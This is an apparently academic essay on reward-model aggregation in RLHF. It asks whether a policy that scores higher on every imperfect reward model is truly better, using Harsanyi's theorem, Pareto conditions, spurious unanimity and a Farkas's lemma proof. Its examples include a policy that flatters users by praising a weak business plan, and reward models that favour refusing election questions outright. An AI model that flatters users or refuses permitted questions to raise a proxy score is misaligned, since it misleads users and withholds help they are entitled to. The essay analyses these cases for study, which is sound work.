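# Whether a policy that scores better on every imperfect reward model is better

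## Reward models, weighted sums and Harsanyi's theorem

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their output. Developers use it for qualities that are hard to write down as a rule, such as helpfulness or a fitting tone. People compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those comparisons. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Developers then train the language model further so that responses with higher scores become more likely. In this setting the language model is usually called the policy, which is a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses.

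A developer may have several reward models, for instance one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Developers commonly multiply each score by a fixed weight, add the results and train the policy on the total. A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 can be used to justify such a sum, but only by assuming that developers should prefer any policy with a higher expected score on every reward model. This assumption is called the Pareto premise, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. It is far from obvious that the premise holds for actual reward models, which measure quality imperfectly, though it would be hard to doubt if they measured it perfectly.

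### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

The standard reward model rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise comparisons, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in detail. Every item has a hidden strength, and the chance that a judge prefers item A to item B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If one writes each strength as the exponential of a score r, the chance depends only on the difference between the scores:

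P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose a reward model gives response A a score of 2.0 and response B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so by the formula, the chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 82%.

Developers usually build the reward model by adding a small output layer to a language model so that it returns a single number. They then adjust the parameters to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the chosen response. In the example, the loss is about 0.20 if the annotator chose A and about 1.70 if the annotator chose B. In the second case, the adjustment moves the two scores closer together.

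Since only differences between scores matter, the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Adding ten to every score for a given prompt doesn't change any predicted choice. It also doesn't change which of two policies has the higher expected score, because both policies answer the same prompts and their expected scores rise by the same amount. Comparing policies by expected score therefore makes sense, even though a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself.

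### Training a policy on the scores

Training starts from a reference policy, usually a model that has already learned to follow instructions. Developers could simply raise the expected score as far as it will go. In practice most of them subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy. With π for the policy, π₀ for the reference policy and β for the strength of the penalty, the objective is

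expected score of π − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. One can estimate it by sampling responses from the trained policy, π, and averaging the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under π to its probability under the reference policy, π₀. It is zero when the two policies are identical and large when the trained policy often produces responses that the reference policy would rarely produce.

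For this objective Lambert derives the best policy exactly. It multiplies the reference probability of each response y to a prompt x by the exponential of the score divided by β, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the rescaling factor. Suppose the reference policy gives each of the two earlier responses, with scores of 2.0 and 0.5, a probability of one half. With β = 1, the best policy gives response A 82%. With β = 0.5, it gives A 95%, the expected score rises from 1.73 to 1.93, and the KL divergence rises from 0.22 to 0.50. A weaker penalty thus raises the score but moves the policy further from the reference policy. The penalty is included because the reward model is only a proxy, and a policy that trains on it for too long can keep gaining score while its answers get worse, which is known as overoptimization.

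### Several reward models and one number

Quality has several parts. Annotators often judge responses against separate criteria such as helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out, and a developer can fit one reward model to each. But the training algorithm needs one number per response. The weighted sum supplies it:

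R(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + … + wₙrₙ(x, y)

Let Jᵢ(π) be the expected score of policy π on reward model i, averaged over prompts and the policy's responses. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so a policy's expected weighted total is w₁J₁(π) + … + wₙJₙ(π).

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, list several alternatives to a weighted sum. One could rank policies by their worst expected score, rank them by the first score and use the second only to break ties, or raise the second score on condition that the first reaches some threshold. Skalse and Abate prove that, outside degenerate cases, no single reward function of the ordinary kind gives the same ranking as any of these rules. A developer who adopts one of them needs a special algorithm, whereas a weighted sum works in standard training code without changes. That is a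 good practical reason to use a sum, but it hardly shows that the sum ranks policies correctly. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, complains that developers often combine objectives ad hoc, without clear justification.

How much the weights matter depends on whether the reward models disagree. A policy is a Pareto improvement on another if its expected score is at least as high on every reward model and higher on at least one. The following table gives invented scores for three policies and their totals under three choices of weights, with the weight on helpfulness listed first.

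| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weights 0.5, 0.5 | Weights 0.9, 0.1 | Weights 1, −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.0 |
| A | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.35 | 1.39 | −1.2 |
| B | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.20 | 1.52 | 0.0 |

Policy A is a Pareto improvement on the reference policy, so it scores higher than the reference under any pair of positive weights. Policy B is not a Pareto improvement on either A or the reference, and whether it beats A depends on the weights. In the last column, which has a negative weight, A ranks below the reference.

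### What Harsanyi proved

Harsanyi's theorem concerns the welfare of a group of people. It relates the members' individual rankings of a set of prospects, which are lotteries over possible outcomes, to a ranking meant to express which prospects are better for the group as a whole.

The first two premises of Harsanyi's theorem are that each individual's ranking follows expected utility theory and that the group's ranking does too. A ranking follows the theory if each outcome can be assigned a number, called its utility, so that one prospect ranks above another exactly when its expected utility is higher. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives the four axioms behind the theory, which require the ranking to be complete, transitive, independent and continuous. Independence means that mixing the same third prospect into two others does not reverse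 their order. Continuity means that a small enough chance of any outcome, however good or bad, can be outweighed.

The remaining premise is a Pareto condition, which ties the group's ranking to the individual ones. In the version that Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, states, the group must be indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. Harsanyi's conclusion is that the group's utility u₀ is then a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant:

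u₀ = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + b

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use an example about two people and some fruit to explain why these general premises lead to addition, and the example also works for reward models. Suppose one reward model scores helpfulness and another scores harmlessness, and a plain response scores zero on both. A second response gains only on helpfulness, a third gains only on harmlessness, and a fourth has both gains. One policy gives the fourth response half the time and the plain one otherwise. Another gives the second response half the time and the third otherwise. The two policies have the same expected score on each reward model, so by the Pareto condition they are equally good overall. Under expected utility theory, a policy's value is the average value of its responses. If the plain response has value zero, the value of the fourth response must therefore equal the sum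 of the values of the second and third.

Harsanyi's theorem does not require the parties to be people. De Meyer and Mongin (1995), in *A note on affine aggregation*, prove a general version for any list of functions whose joint values form a convex set, meaning that every average of two attainable combinations is also attainable. Expected scores satisfy this condition because a developer can mix two policies. If the developer uses each policy for a random half of the prompts, every expected score of the mixture is halfway between the scores of the two policies.

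### Three Pareto conditions

Pareto indifference, the condition in Mongin's statement, is the least demanding of three conditions and does not determine the signs of the weights. Pitis chooses it for that reason, because if everyone except a sociopath is indifferent between two options, the group may want the opposite of what the sociopath wants. The weights 1 and −2 in the table also satisfy it, since two policies with identical scores always receive identical totals. Pareto indifference alone therefore gives no reason to prefer policy A to the reference policy.

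It is still a substantial demand. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* is a forum post that applies the theorem to a benevolent AI. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal to give an AI the values that humanity would endorse on reflection. The post's author imagines a reader asking what harm there is in the AI having a preference where no person has one, and concedes that a weak preference would do no harm. The question is more pressing with reward models, because two policies with the same expected scores may still differ in true reward, the quality that the reward models are supposed to track and that nobody observes directly.

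The weak form of the Pareto condition adds a direction. If every party ranks one prospect at least as high as another, the group must do so too. This rules out negative weights. It does allow a weight of zero, so a developer who ignores one of the reward models altogether still complies with it. (Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, uses the name Semistrong Pareto for this condition; economists keep "weak Pareto" for a slightly different one.)

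The strong form also requires the group to strictly prefer a prospect that at least one party ranks higher and none ranks lower. Every weight must then be positive, since a gain on any single reward model with no loss on the others must raise the weighted sum. Mongin obtains the same three results about the signs of the weights in a more general setting, where one rule has to produce the group's ranking for every possible set of individual utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi used the indifference condition in 1955 and suggested the strong one in a footnote.

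None of the three conditions determines how large the weights should be. A weight is also meaningful only relative to the scale of its reward model, because multiplying all of that model's scores by ten and dividing its weight by ten leaves the total unchanged.

### The theorem in machine learning

Most work that applies Harsanyi's theorem to AI treats people as the parties. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the argument as it appears in work on AI alignment, citing Critch and Russell (2017) and Demski (2018). Its premises are that an AI system should follow the expected-utility axioms, that the people it serves follow them too, and that if all of those people prefer one outcome to another, so should the system. The conclusion is that the system's utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize this argument because they reject aggregate preferences as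 the target of alignment.

*Servant of Many Masters* (2017) gives a formal result for a system that serves two people. If the two hold the same beliefs about the environment, a policy is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy would be a Pareto improvement on it, if and only if it maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities. According to *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), a sum with fixed weights is in general incompatible with Pareto optimality when the parties' beliefs differ. This problem does not arise for reward models, because their expected scores are all averages over the same prompts and the same policy's responses.

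Skalse and Abate extend Harsanyi's theorem to reinforcement learning. They consider an agent with several reward functions and any rule for ranking policies by their expected rewards. They prove that if some single reward function reproduces the ranking, then a weighted sum of the original reward functions does too. This does not follow directly from Harsanyi's result, which covers all lotteries over a finite set of outcomes. In reinforcement learning, there may be infinitely many possible courses of events, and only some distributions over them can come from a policy. The weights in Skalse and Abate's theorem may be positive, negative or zero. They do not require that a Pareto improvement rank higher, although they remark that a reasonable objective presumably would rank it higher.

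Pitis starts from Pareto indifference and finds a different obstacle, which arises when objectives discount the future at different rates. It does not arise for a reward model that scores each finished response once. The work closest to this case is *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021), which compares combining reward functions to combining different agents' utilities. It cites Harsanyi for using a weighted sum when the utilities are correctly specified.

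### The argument for the weighted sum

One can build an argument for training on a weighted sum of learned reward models from these materials, though none of the authors above makes it in this form.

1. Each reward model ranks policies by their expected score.
2. The ranking of policies that a developer ought to use satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
3. If one policy has a higher expected score than another on every reward model, the developer ought to prefer it. (This is the Pareto premise.)
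4. Therefore the ranking that the developer ought to use is that of a weighted sum of expected scores, in which no weight is negative and at least one is positive.
5. Therefore the developer ought to train the policy on such a sum.

The first premise is true by construction, and the second can be granted, but the theorem's conclusion does not follow without the second. Suppose a developer ranks policies by their worst expected score. This ranking satisfies the third premise, because if every score rises, so does the lowest. But it is not a weighted sum of the scores, because it violates the independence axiom, which is part of the second premise. For example, a policy that scores 1 and 0 ties with one that scores 0 and 1, since each has a worst score of 0. Independence requires an even mixture of the two to tie with them as well, but the mixture scores one half on both reward models and so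 ranks higher.

Unlike the three Pareto conditions, the third premise applies only when every score is strictly higher. It still implies the weak form if some policy C scores higher than some policy D on every reward model. Suppose that policy A scores at least as high as policy B on every reward model, with some ties. If a small share of C is mixed into A and an equal share of D into B, the first mixture scores higher than the second on every reward model, so the developer ought to prefer it. As the share shrinks to zero, continuity implies that A is at least as good as B. This gives the non-negative weights in step 4. At least one of them must be positive, because the developer strictly prefers C to D.

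Step 5 covers only the scores, not the KL penalty. The penalty depends on the policy's own probabilities, so it is not the expected score of any fixed reward model. One can regard it as a way to limit how far training changes the policy, rather than as part of what the developer values.

The remaining premise to dispute is Pareto. It has a strong rationale when applied to people. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe it as an expression of ethical individualism, the view that the goodness of a prospect depends only on how good it is for each individual. On that view, if everybody gains, nothing counts against the change. This rationale doesn't extend to reward models, because nobody cares about their scores for their own sake. Developers care about the true reward, which may fall while all the scores rise.

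How much this weakens the argument depends on how far the true reward can fall. Nascimento relaxes the weak form so that the aggregate may rank a unanimously favoured alternative lower, as long as the shortfall in utility never exceeds a fixed amount ε. Some weighted sum with non-negative weights then stays within ε/2 of the aggregate utility everywhere. On a scale where the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1, if the condition never fails by more than 0.1, some weighted sum is never off by more than 0.05, which few developers would worry about. If a policy that every reward model favours can be worse by the full 1 point, the bound is trivial, because a constant 0.5, with all weights at zero, also satisfies it.

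## What the reward models stand for, and whose agreement counts

Any argument for the Pareto premise depends on what the reward models' scores represent. They may represent several groups of people, several qualities of a response, or several attempts to measure the same thing. The training code looks the same in all three cases, but a rise in every score means something different in each, and the reason for acting on it differs too.

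### Groups, qualities and estimates

Suppose the developer of a medical assistant fits one reward model to patients' comparisons of responses and another to doctors' comparisons. If both reward models are accurate and a new policy raises both scores, then both patients and doctors prefer the new policy. One reason to act on their agreement is that both groups have a right to a say. Another is that people tend to benefit from getting what they prefer. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* adds a reason from bargaining. Two states that might build an AI system together could instead build separate ones, which might lead to an arms race. The joint system has to serve both states well enough that neither leaves to build its own.

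When the reward models stand for qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, they don't represent people whose judgment we could defer to. If both scores rise and both are accurate, the new policy is more helpful and more harmless. It could still be worse overall if it has become less honest, which neither reward model measures. Concluding that it is better overall also requires that more of each quality is always an improvement when the others stay the same. Politeness doesn't meet this condition, because readers find an overly polite answer insincere.

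A developer could also fit five reward models to different samples from the same set of comparisons. All five then estimate the same quality, so five higher scores are evidence that this quality has risen. The evidence is weaker if the models share errors, just as five thermometers above the same radiator are hardly better than one for telling whether a room has warmed up.

In practice these cases overlap, because a score is always an estimate of something. The patients' reward model estimates what patients prefer, and a helpfulness model estimates how helpful a response is. The Pareto premise therefore combines two claims. The first is that when every score rises, whatever each score estimates rises too. The second is that when every group gains, or every quality improves, the policy is better overall. Economists and philosophers who discuss Pareto conditions are mostly concerned with the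 second claim, as it applies to groups. Five scores that estimate the same quality are only evidence about that quality, so the premise then depends on whether higher scores mean higher quality.

### What people prefer and what is good for them

Even for groups of people, "every group gains" has two meanings. Broome (1991), in *Weighing goods*, a book on ethics that uses methods from economics, separates two principles. The Pareto principle for preferences holds that if everyone prefers A to B, then A is better than B. The principle of personal good holds that if A is better than B for everyone, then A is better than B. Broome accepts the second principle and rejects the first as a hybrid of preferences and good. He thinks people's preferences may determine what ought to happen, as they do in a democracy, and each person's good contributes to the general good. But he thinks no sound principle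 leads directly from preferences to the general good.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, makes the same separation with the example of a smoker who prefers to go on smoking although stopping would be better for him. Unlike Broome, he allows a principle about preferences, but only if it also takes account of people's reasons for them. Part of the confusion comes from the word "utility", which, according to *Lessons from economics*, economists use both for a person's wellbeing and for a number that merely represents her preferences. Harsanyi assumed that a person's good consists in the satisfaction of her preferences, but *General and Personal Good*, a handbook chapter on his theorem, points out that his conclusion does not depend on this assumption. One can therefore apply the theorem to either preferences or good, and it does not determine which to use.

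A reward model's score is a prediction based on recorded choices, so it is only evidence of what annotators prefer and, less directly, of what is good for users. Suppose a user asks for feedback on a weak business plan, and annotators from every group like the response that praises it. Reward models that score the praise highly are accurate about preferences. A policy that praises more meets the condition of the preference principle, but not that of the principle of personal good, because the praise may cost the user her savings. If the reward models instead gave high scores to a kind of response that no annotator had ever seen and that all of them would dislike, neither principle would apply.

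This makes the Pareto premise harder to defend. The principle of personal good is much easier to accept than the preference principle, but the scores are only indirect evidence that its condition holds. They are more direct evidence that the preference principle's condition holds, but that principle has a further weakness.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, imagine two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel at dawn, though either can still back out. Each man assigns a value of 1 to winning, 0 to no duel and −5 to losing, which would be fatal. If a man believes that he will win with probability p, his expected value from the duel is

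p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−5) = 6p − 5

This is positive only if p is greater than 5/6, or about 83%. If each man is 90% sure that he will win, each expects to gain 0.4, and both prefer the duel. But only one of them can win. If they agreed on each man's chance of winning, whatever those chances were, their expected values would add up to −4, because the winner gains 1 and the loser loses 5. At least one of them would back out.

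By the Pareto principle for preferences, society should rank the duel above no duel. Gilboa and colleagues find this unconvincing, since the two men agree only because their disagreements about values and about facts cancel out. They cite a similar point by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa about a panel of experts, who may all prefer one option even though their average values and average probabilities favour another. This is also true of the duel, since averaged over the two men, either outcome of the duel is worth −2 and no duel is worth 0.

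Mongin calls such agreement spurious unanimity. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. Some expect the bridge to end the country's traditional way of life, and they welcome that. Others cherish that way of life and expect the bridge to leave it alone. Mongin argues that an outside observer deciding whether to build the bridge needs a reason, and that a bare preference isn't one. Under the Pareto principle, the observer can only draw on the individuals' own reasons, which here contradict each other. The agreement therefore gives the observer no reason for or against building the bridge.

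This problem can affect reward models even though their expected scores are all averages over the same responses. Annotators can disagree about the facts that make an answer good, and their comparisons reflect their beliefs.

Suppose that supporters of two political parties compare responses to questions about an election. Each side values an answer that subtly favours it at 1, an answer that favours the other side at −1 and a refusal at 0. Each side is 80% sure that the assistant's answers favour the other, so it values an answer at 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 and prefers a refusal. If two reward models, one for each side, reproduce these values exactly, a policy that refuses every such question scores 0.6 higher on both than a policy that answers. But whichever side the answers actually favour, an answer is worth 1 to one group and −1 to the other. Its average value is 0, the same as a refusal, so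 the whole gain in score comes from beliefs that cannot both be right.

### Restricted Pareto conditions

If opposing beliefs cause the problem, one remedy is to apply the Pareto condition only where beliefs agree. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler require society to be indifferent between two options when every individual is, but only if everyone agrees on the probabilities of the options' outcomes. They prove that this condition holds exactly when society's utility function is a linear combination of the individual utility functions and its probabilities are a linear combination of the individual probabilities.

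Mongin describes an impossibility result that applies without such a restriction, when people differ in both their beliefs and their values. If society follows expected utility theory and must endorse every strict preference that all individuals share, then under some technical conditions it has to adopt either the beliefs or the values of one individual.

So the restricted theorem still gives a weighted sum, but the sum is of the values people attach to outcomes, and the averaged beliefs enter separately. If annotators had to guess at the facts, a score fitted to their comparisons is instead an expected value based on their own beliefs, which already mixes those beliefs with their values. The restricted theorem doesn't support adding such scores.

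Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a weaker restriction. Everyone affected by a change must prefer it given their own beliefs, and there must be at least one belief that would lead all of them to prefer it if they all held it. In one of their examples, an inventor is 90% sure that her company will succeed but doesn't want to risk her own money. An investor, who thinks the chance is only 30%, puts up $1 million in return for half of a possible profit of $10 million. His expected gain is $0.8 million at 30% and would be larger at 90%, so either person's belief would justify the deal for both. The 2004 condition does not cover this deal because the two disagree about the chance of success. The 2013 condition allows it but still rules out the duel.

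The 2013 paper also proves that a test without probabilities is equivalent. For every set of non-negative weights on the affected people that add up to one, there must be a possible state of the world in which the change raises the weighted total of their values. The duel fails with equal weights because the total falls from 0 to −2 whoever wins. The policy of refusing election questions also fails with equal weights, because the total is 0 with or without the refusal.

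It is less clear whether a difference in values alone can also make agreement spurious. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* compares two exchanges. In one, Alice prefers apples, Bob prefers bananas, and they swap fruit. In the other, Ann and Bill bet a dollar on the price of oil because they disagree about where it is going. The two exchanges are mathematically the same, and each person's expected utility rises from 1 to 4/3. But the paper argues that only the bet is suspect, because Ann's and Bill's beliefs cannot both be right, while tastes cannot be wrong.

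Mongin is stricter. He changes the bridge example so that everyone knows the bridge will both destroy the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group wants only the first effect and the other wants only the second, but each thinks the bridge is worthwhile on balance. Mongin still denies that their agreement settles the matter. His view seems too strict if the purpose is to give people what they want, since nobody is mistaken and everyone gets a result they prefer. It is more plausible if the purpose is to find out whether the bridge is good.

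Applying any of these restrictions to reward models would require information that the scores don't contain. A score of 0.6 could come from a preference for short answers or from a false belief about medicine. To tell which, a developer would have to ask annotators for their reasons, or establish the facts first and then ask which response they prefer.

### The charge of paternalism

One objection to such restrictions is that they are paternalistic. If two adults want to bet on the price of oil and nobody else is affected, it is hard to see why a third person's doubts about their beliefs should count. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler argue only that society should not cite the men's agreement to justify the duel, not that society should forbid it. Broome expects economists to make a similar complaint when he writes about people's good instead of their preferences. He answers that merely speaking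 of a person's good, which may or may not depend on what she prefers, isn't paternalistic. Mongin adds that his criticism does not assume that anyone is irrational, since each person in his examples may reason well from their own beliefs.

The complaint is strongest for private deals, where the alternative to interfering is to leave people alone. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* contrasts such deals with decisions that someone has to make for a whole country, such as whether to use nuclear power. Leaving people alone is not an option there. Choosing a policy for a widely used assistant is closer to the nuclear power decision, because the developer has to release some policy.

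The complaint has no force on behalf of a reward model, whatever force it has on behalf of people, because a reward model has no wishes to disregard. A developer who distrusts its score can lower its weight, retrain it or delete it without wronging it. The developer might, however, wrong the people whose comparisons went into it. If patients really do prefer the new medical assistant, a developer who rejects it because doctors know better may be treating the patients paternalistically. But a developer who has evidence that the score mismeasures what patients want is not overriding them. When the reward models stand for qualities, or are repeated estimates of one quality, even this indirect complaint usually does not apply.

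A unanimous improvement in reward model scores is much easier to reject than a unanimous human choice. It can be rejected by showing that the models' agreement is poor evidence, whereas rejecting the human choice requires showing that the people's agreement lacks authority.

### Mistakes in the same direction

The analogy with spurious unanimity also fails in a way that further weakens the premise, because reward models may share the same mistake. In the duel, the two men's errors point in opposite directions, and the 2004 and 2013 restrictions both work by detecting the conflict between them. But suppose two groups of annotators both falsely believe that a long list of citations makes an answer reliable. The two reward models then favour such answers for the same reason. Since one belief justifies both preferences, the agreement satisfies both restrictions even though the belief is false.

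*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* touches on this problem when it explains why the hypothetical common belief may lie outside the range of beliefs people actually hold. If each person may be wrong, it is hard to rule out that they are all wrong. If each belief is like a single measurement of a true probability, a reasonable margin of error will extend beyond the highest and lowest measurements. This is a good reason to consider more beliefs, but it doesn't protect against a shared mistake. The 2013 condition requires only that some common belief would justify the change, and the shared mistaken belief meets that requirement.

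Unanimous opinion can be evidence for the opposite conclusion. Mongin describes an urn of mostly black balls, where, say, one in ten is white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer then asks each of them whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even or odd. Someone who drew a black ball will answer "even", since the other person probably drew black too and zero is an even number. Someone who drew a white ball will answer "odd" with 90% confidence. If both answer "odd", the observer can work out that both drew white, so the number of white balls drawn is two, which is even.

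The two people would correct themselves if they heard each other's answers. Reward models have no such correction, since a developer normally computes each score separately. If two reward models both give an extraordinary score to a response unlike anything in their training data, a developer who knows this may reasonably become more suspicious of the response.

The urn is also a problem for restricted Pareto conditions. Mongin shows that if an observer follows expected utility theory, even a condition limited to people who agree in both their probabilities and their values implies that the observer must accept unanimous beliefs. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises the related objection that the condition of Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler can bind society to a preference that everyone would give up after pooling their private information. A planner who knew enough about people's beliefs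 to apply the condition would already know enough to pool that information. With reward models, the equivalent of pooling is to investigate why the scores rose before accepting that the policy improved.

### Two estimates of one reward

*Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* deals with reward functions that estimate the same target. In its opening example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always picks cake. A method that learns from her words infers that she prefers toast, while one that learns from her choices infers that she prefers cake. At least one of the inferred reward functions is confidently wrong, so the two do not meet the paper's condition for applying Harsanyi's theorem, which is that the utilities are correctly specified.

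The paper's method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), produces a probability distribution over possible true rewards rather than a single sum, so that an agent can avoid irreversible steps and ask Alice for more information. The paper lists four properties that such a distribution should have, and one of them concerns agreement. If the two input rewards lead to the same behaviour, most rewards in the distribution should lead to it too. The strong version applies to each feature of the behaviour separately. If an agent would produce the same amount of a feature under either input, it must produce that amount under every reward in the distribution.

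Plain addition fails the strong version. For example, suppose the paper's test environment, a small simulated kitchen, had enough flour for only one dish.

| Dish | Reward learned from words | Reward learned from choices | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toast | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Cake | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Pasta | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Toast or cake, by coin toss | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

In this example, the strong requirement conflicts with the Pareto premise. The strong requirement rules out pasta because an agent that maximizes either input alone makes none, although an agent that maximizes the sum makes only pasta. But pasta scores higher than the coin toss on both inputs, so by the Pareto premise a developer ought to prefer it.

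MIRD satisfies the strong requirement. Every reward in its distribution leads to some mixture of the behaviours that the two inputs produce, which here means toast, cake or a random choice between them. This guarantees that the expected result, measured by the true reward, is at least as good as that of maximizing the worse of the two inputs alone. Addition offers no such guarantee. If Alice is allergic to pasta and its true value is −10, both inputs overrate it and adding them selects it. But if either input is correct, pasta is worth 2 to Alice and the coin toss only 1.5 on average. Whether to follow the inputs where they agree therefore depends on whether they are more likely to be wrong one at a time or both at once.

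The paper's experiment shows the same dilemma. Its two inputs strongly reward different dishes, cake and toast, and mildly reward pasta. If we trust the inputs where they agree, which is on not making pasta, the agent should turn the flour into dough, which can be used for both cake and toast. If we suspect that both inputs are partly wrong, the agent should leave the flour alone, because pasta needs flour, not dough. The combination methods that produced one of these behaviours did not produce the other.

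*Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* acknowledges that its requirement may cause problems when both inputs agree on undesirable behaviour. The more a method relies on what the inputs have in common, the less it protects against errors in them. MIRD's guarantee has the same limit, because it compares the result only with what each input would produce on its own. If toast and cake are both bad for Alice, the guarantee still allows the agent to make the worse one.

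## The exact condition under which agreement guarantees improvement

A rise in every score guarantees a better policy only if the true reward depends on the scores in a particular way. One can derive the exact form of this dependence under two assumptions. The first is that the set of possible responses is finite, which is true of language models because developers limit response length. The second is that a policy can be any probability distribution over these responses, which is an idealization because no actual network can produce every distribution.

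### The condition

Let r*(x, y) be the true reward of response y to prompt x, and let J*(π) be the average true reward of policy π. Suppose a developer wants a guarantee that whenever one policy scores at least as high as another on every reward model, its true reward is at least as high too. This is the weak form of the Pareto condition, applied to the true reward. The guarantee holds if and only if there are weights, none of them negative, and a constant b(x) for each prompt such that, for every prompt and response,

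r*(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + … + wₙrₙ(x, y) + b(x)

The Pareto premise, which requires every score to be strictly higher, guarantees improvement under the same condition if at least one weight is also positive. This result assumes that some policy scores strictly higher than another on every reward model.

Half of the proof is short. If the equation holds, averaging it over prompts and responses gives the difference in true reward between two policies π and π′:

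J*(π) − J*(π′) = w₁(J₁(π) − J₁(π′)) + … + wₙ(Jₙ(π) − Jₙ(π′))

The constants cancel because both policies answer the same prompts. If no score falls, no term on the right is negative, so the true reward doesn't fall either.

The weights must be the same for every prompt. Suppose one reward model scores accuracy and another scores tone, and half of the prompts are medical questions while the other half ask for jokes. The true reward is three times accuracy plus tone for the medical questions, and accuracy plus three times tone for the jokes. A new policy loses 1 point of accuracy and gains 2 points of tone on the medical questions, and gains 2 points of accuracy and loses 1 point of tone on the jokes. Both average scores rise by half a point, but the true reward falls by 1 point on both kinds of prompt. A developer could avoid this by accepting a new policy only if neither score falls on any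 prompt. The weights could then differ between prompts, but far fewer policies would pass.

It is also not enough that a higher score never makes a response worse. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a training method that gives credit for brevity only when the answer is correct. Suppose quality works the same way, so that a wrong answer is worth 0 at any length, a long correct answer 1 and a short correct answer 2. Suppose also that one reward model detects correctness perfectly and another detects brevity perfectly, each scoring 1 or 0.

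- Policy A gives a short correct answer 45% of the time and a long wrong answer otherwise. It scores 0.45 on both reward models, and its true reward is 0.9.
- Policy B gives a long correct answer half of the time and a short wrong answer otherwise. It scores 0.5 on both, and its true reward is 0.5.

Policy B has the higher expected score on both reward models but is much worse, even though neither reward model is wrong. Which policy is better here depends on how often the two qualities occur in the same answer, and the expected scores don't measure that.

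### The other half of the proof

It remains to show that the guarantee fails whenever the equation does. This follows from Farkas's lemma, a result about linear inequalities from 1902, which *Farkas' Lemma and Complete Indifference* (2024) states as a choice between two possibilities. Take several lists of numbers, all of the same length, and a target list. The product of two lists means the sum of their entries multiplied position by position. Then exactly one of the following is true (with the signs arranged to suit the present purpose):

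- One can build the target by multiplying the given lists by non-negative numbers and adding the results.
- There is a further list z whose product with every given list is zero or positive, while its product with the target is negative.

*Efficiency in Random Resource Allocation and Social Choice* (2022) explains the lemma with a rule of thumb. If a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted combination of them is an impossible inequality. For example, no number x is both at least 3 and at most 2, and adding x ≥ 3 to −x ≥ −2 gives 0 ≥ 1. Here, the inequalities require that no score falls and that the true reward falls. If they have no solution, the multipliers that produce the contradiction are the weights on the reward models.

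For a single prompt, the proof goes as follows.

1. If there are m possible responses, each reward model supplies a list of m scores, and the true reward is also a list of m numbers. Make the true reward the target. Add a list of ones and a list of minus ones to the given lists, so that the constant b can be positive or negative.
2. If one can build the target, the equation holds. If not, there is a list z whose product with each list of scores is zero or positive and whose product with the true reward is negative.
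3. The product of z with the list of ones is the sum of z's entries, and its product with the list of minus ones is the opposite of that sum. Neither is negative, so the entries of z add up to zero. This means that z describes a transfer of probability, from the responses with negative entries to those with positive entries.
4. Take any policy that gives every response some probability, and add a small multiple of z to its probabilities. They still add up to one, and if the multiple is small enough, none of them falls below zero. The result is therefore another policy.
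5. The new policy scores at least as high on every reward model, and its true reward is lower. So the guarantee fails.

*Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021) proves a similar result about merging two groups of people in the same way, by applying the lemma and then taking a step small enough to stay inside the permitted set. When there are several prompts, we add a pair of constant lists for each prompt, so that the transfer takes place among the responses to that prompt. Each prompt therefore has its own constant, while the weights are the same for all prompts.

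### Three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, including a plain one and a padded one that is long and repetitive. Readers prefer the plain response to the padded one, but both reward models give the padded one their highest score.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Padded | 2 | 1.5 | −1 |

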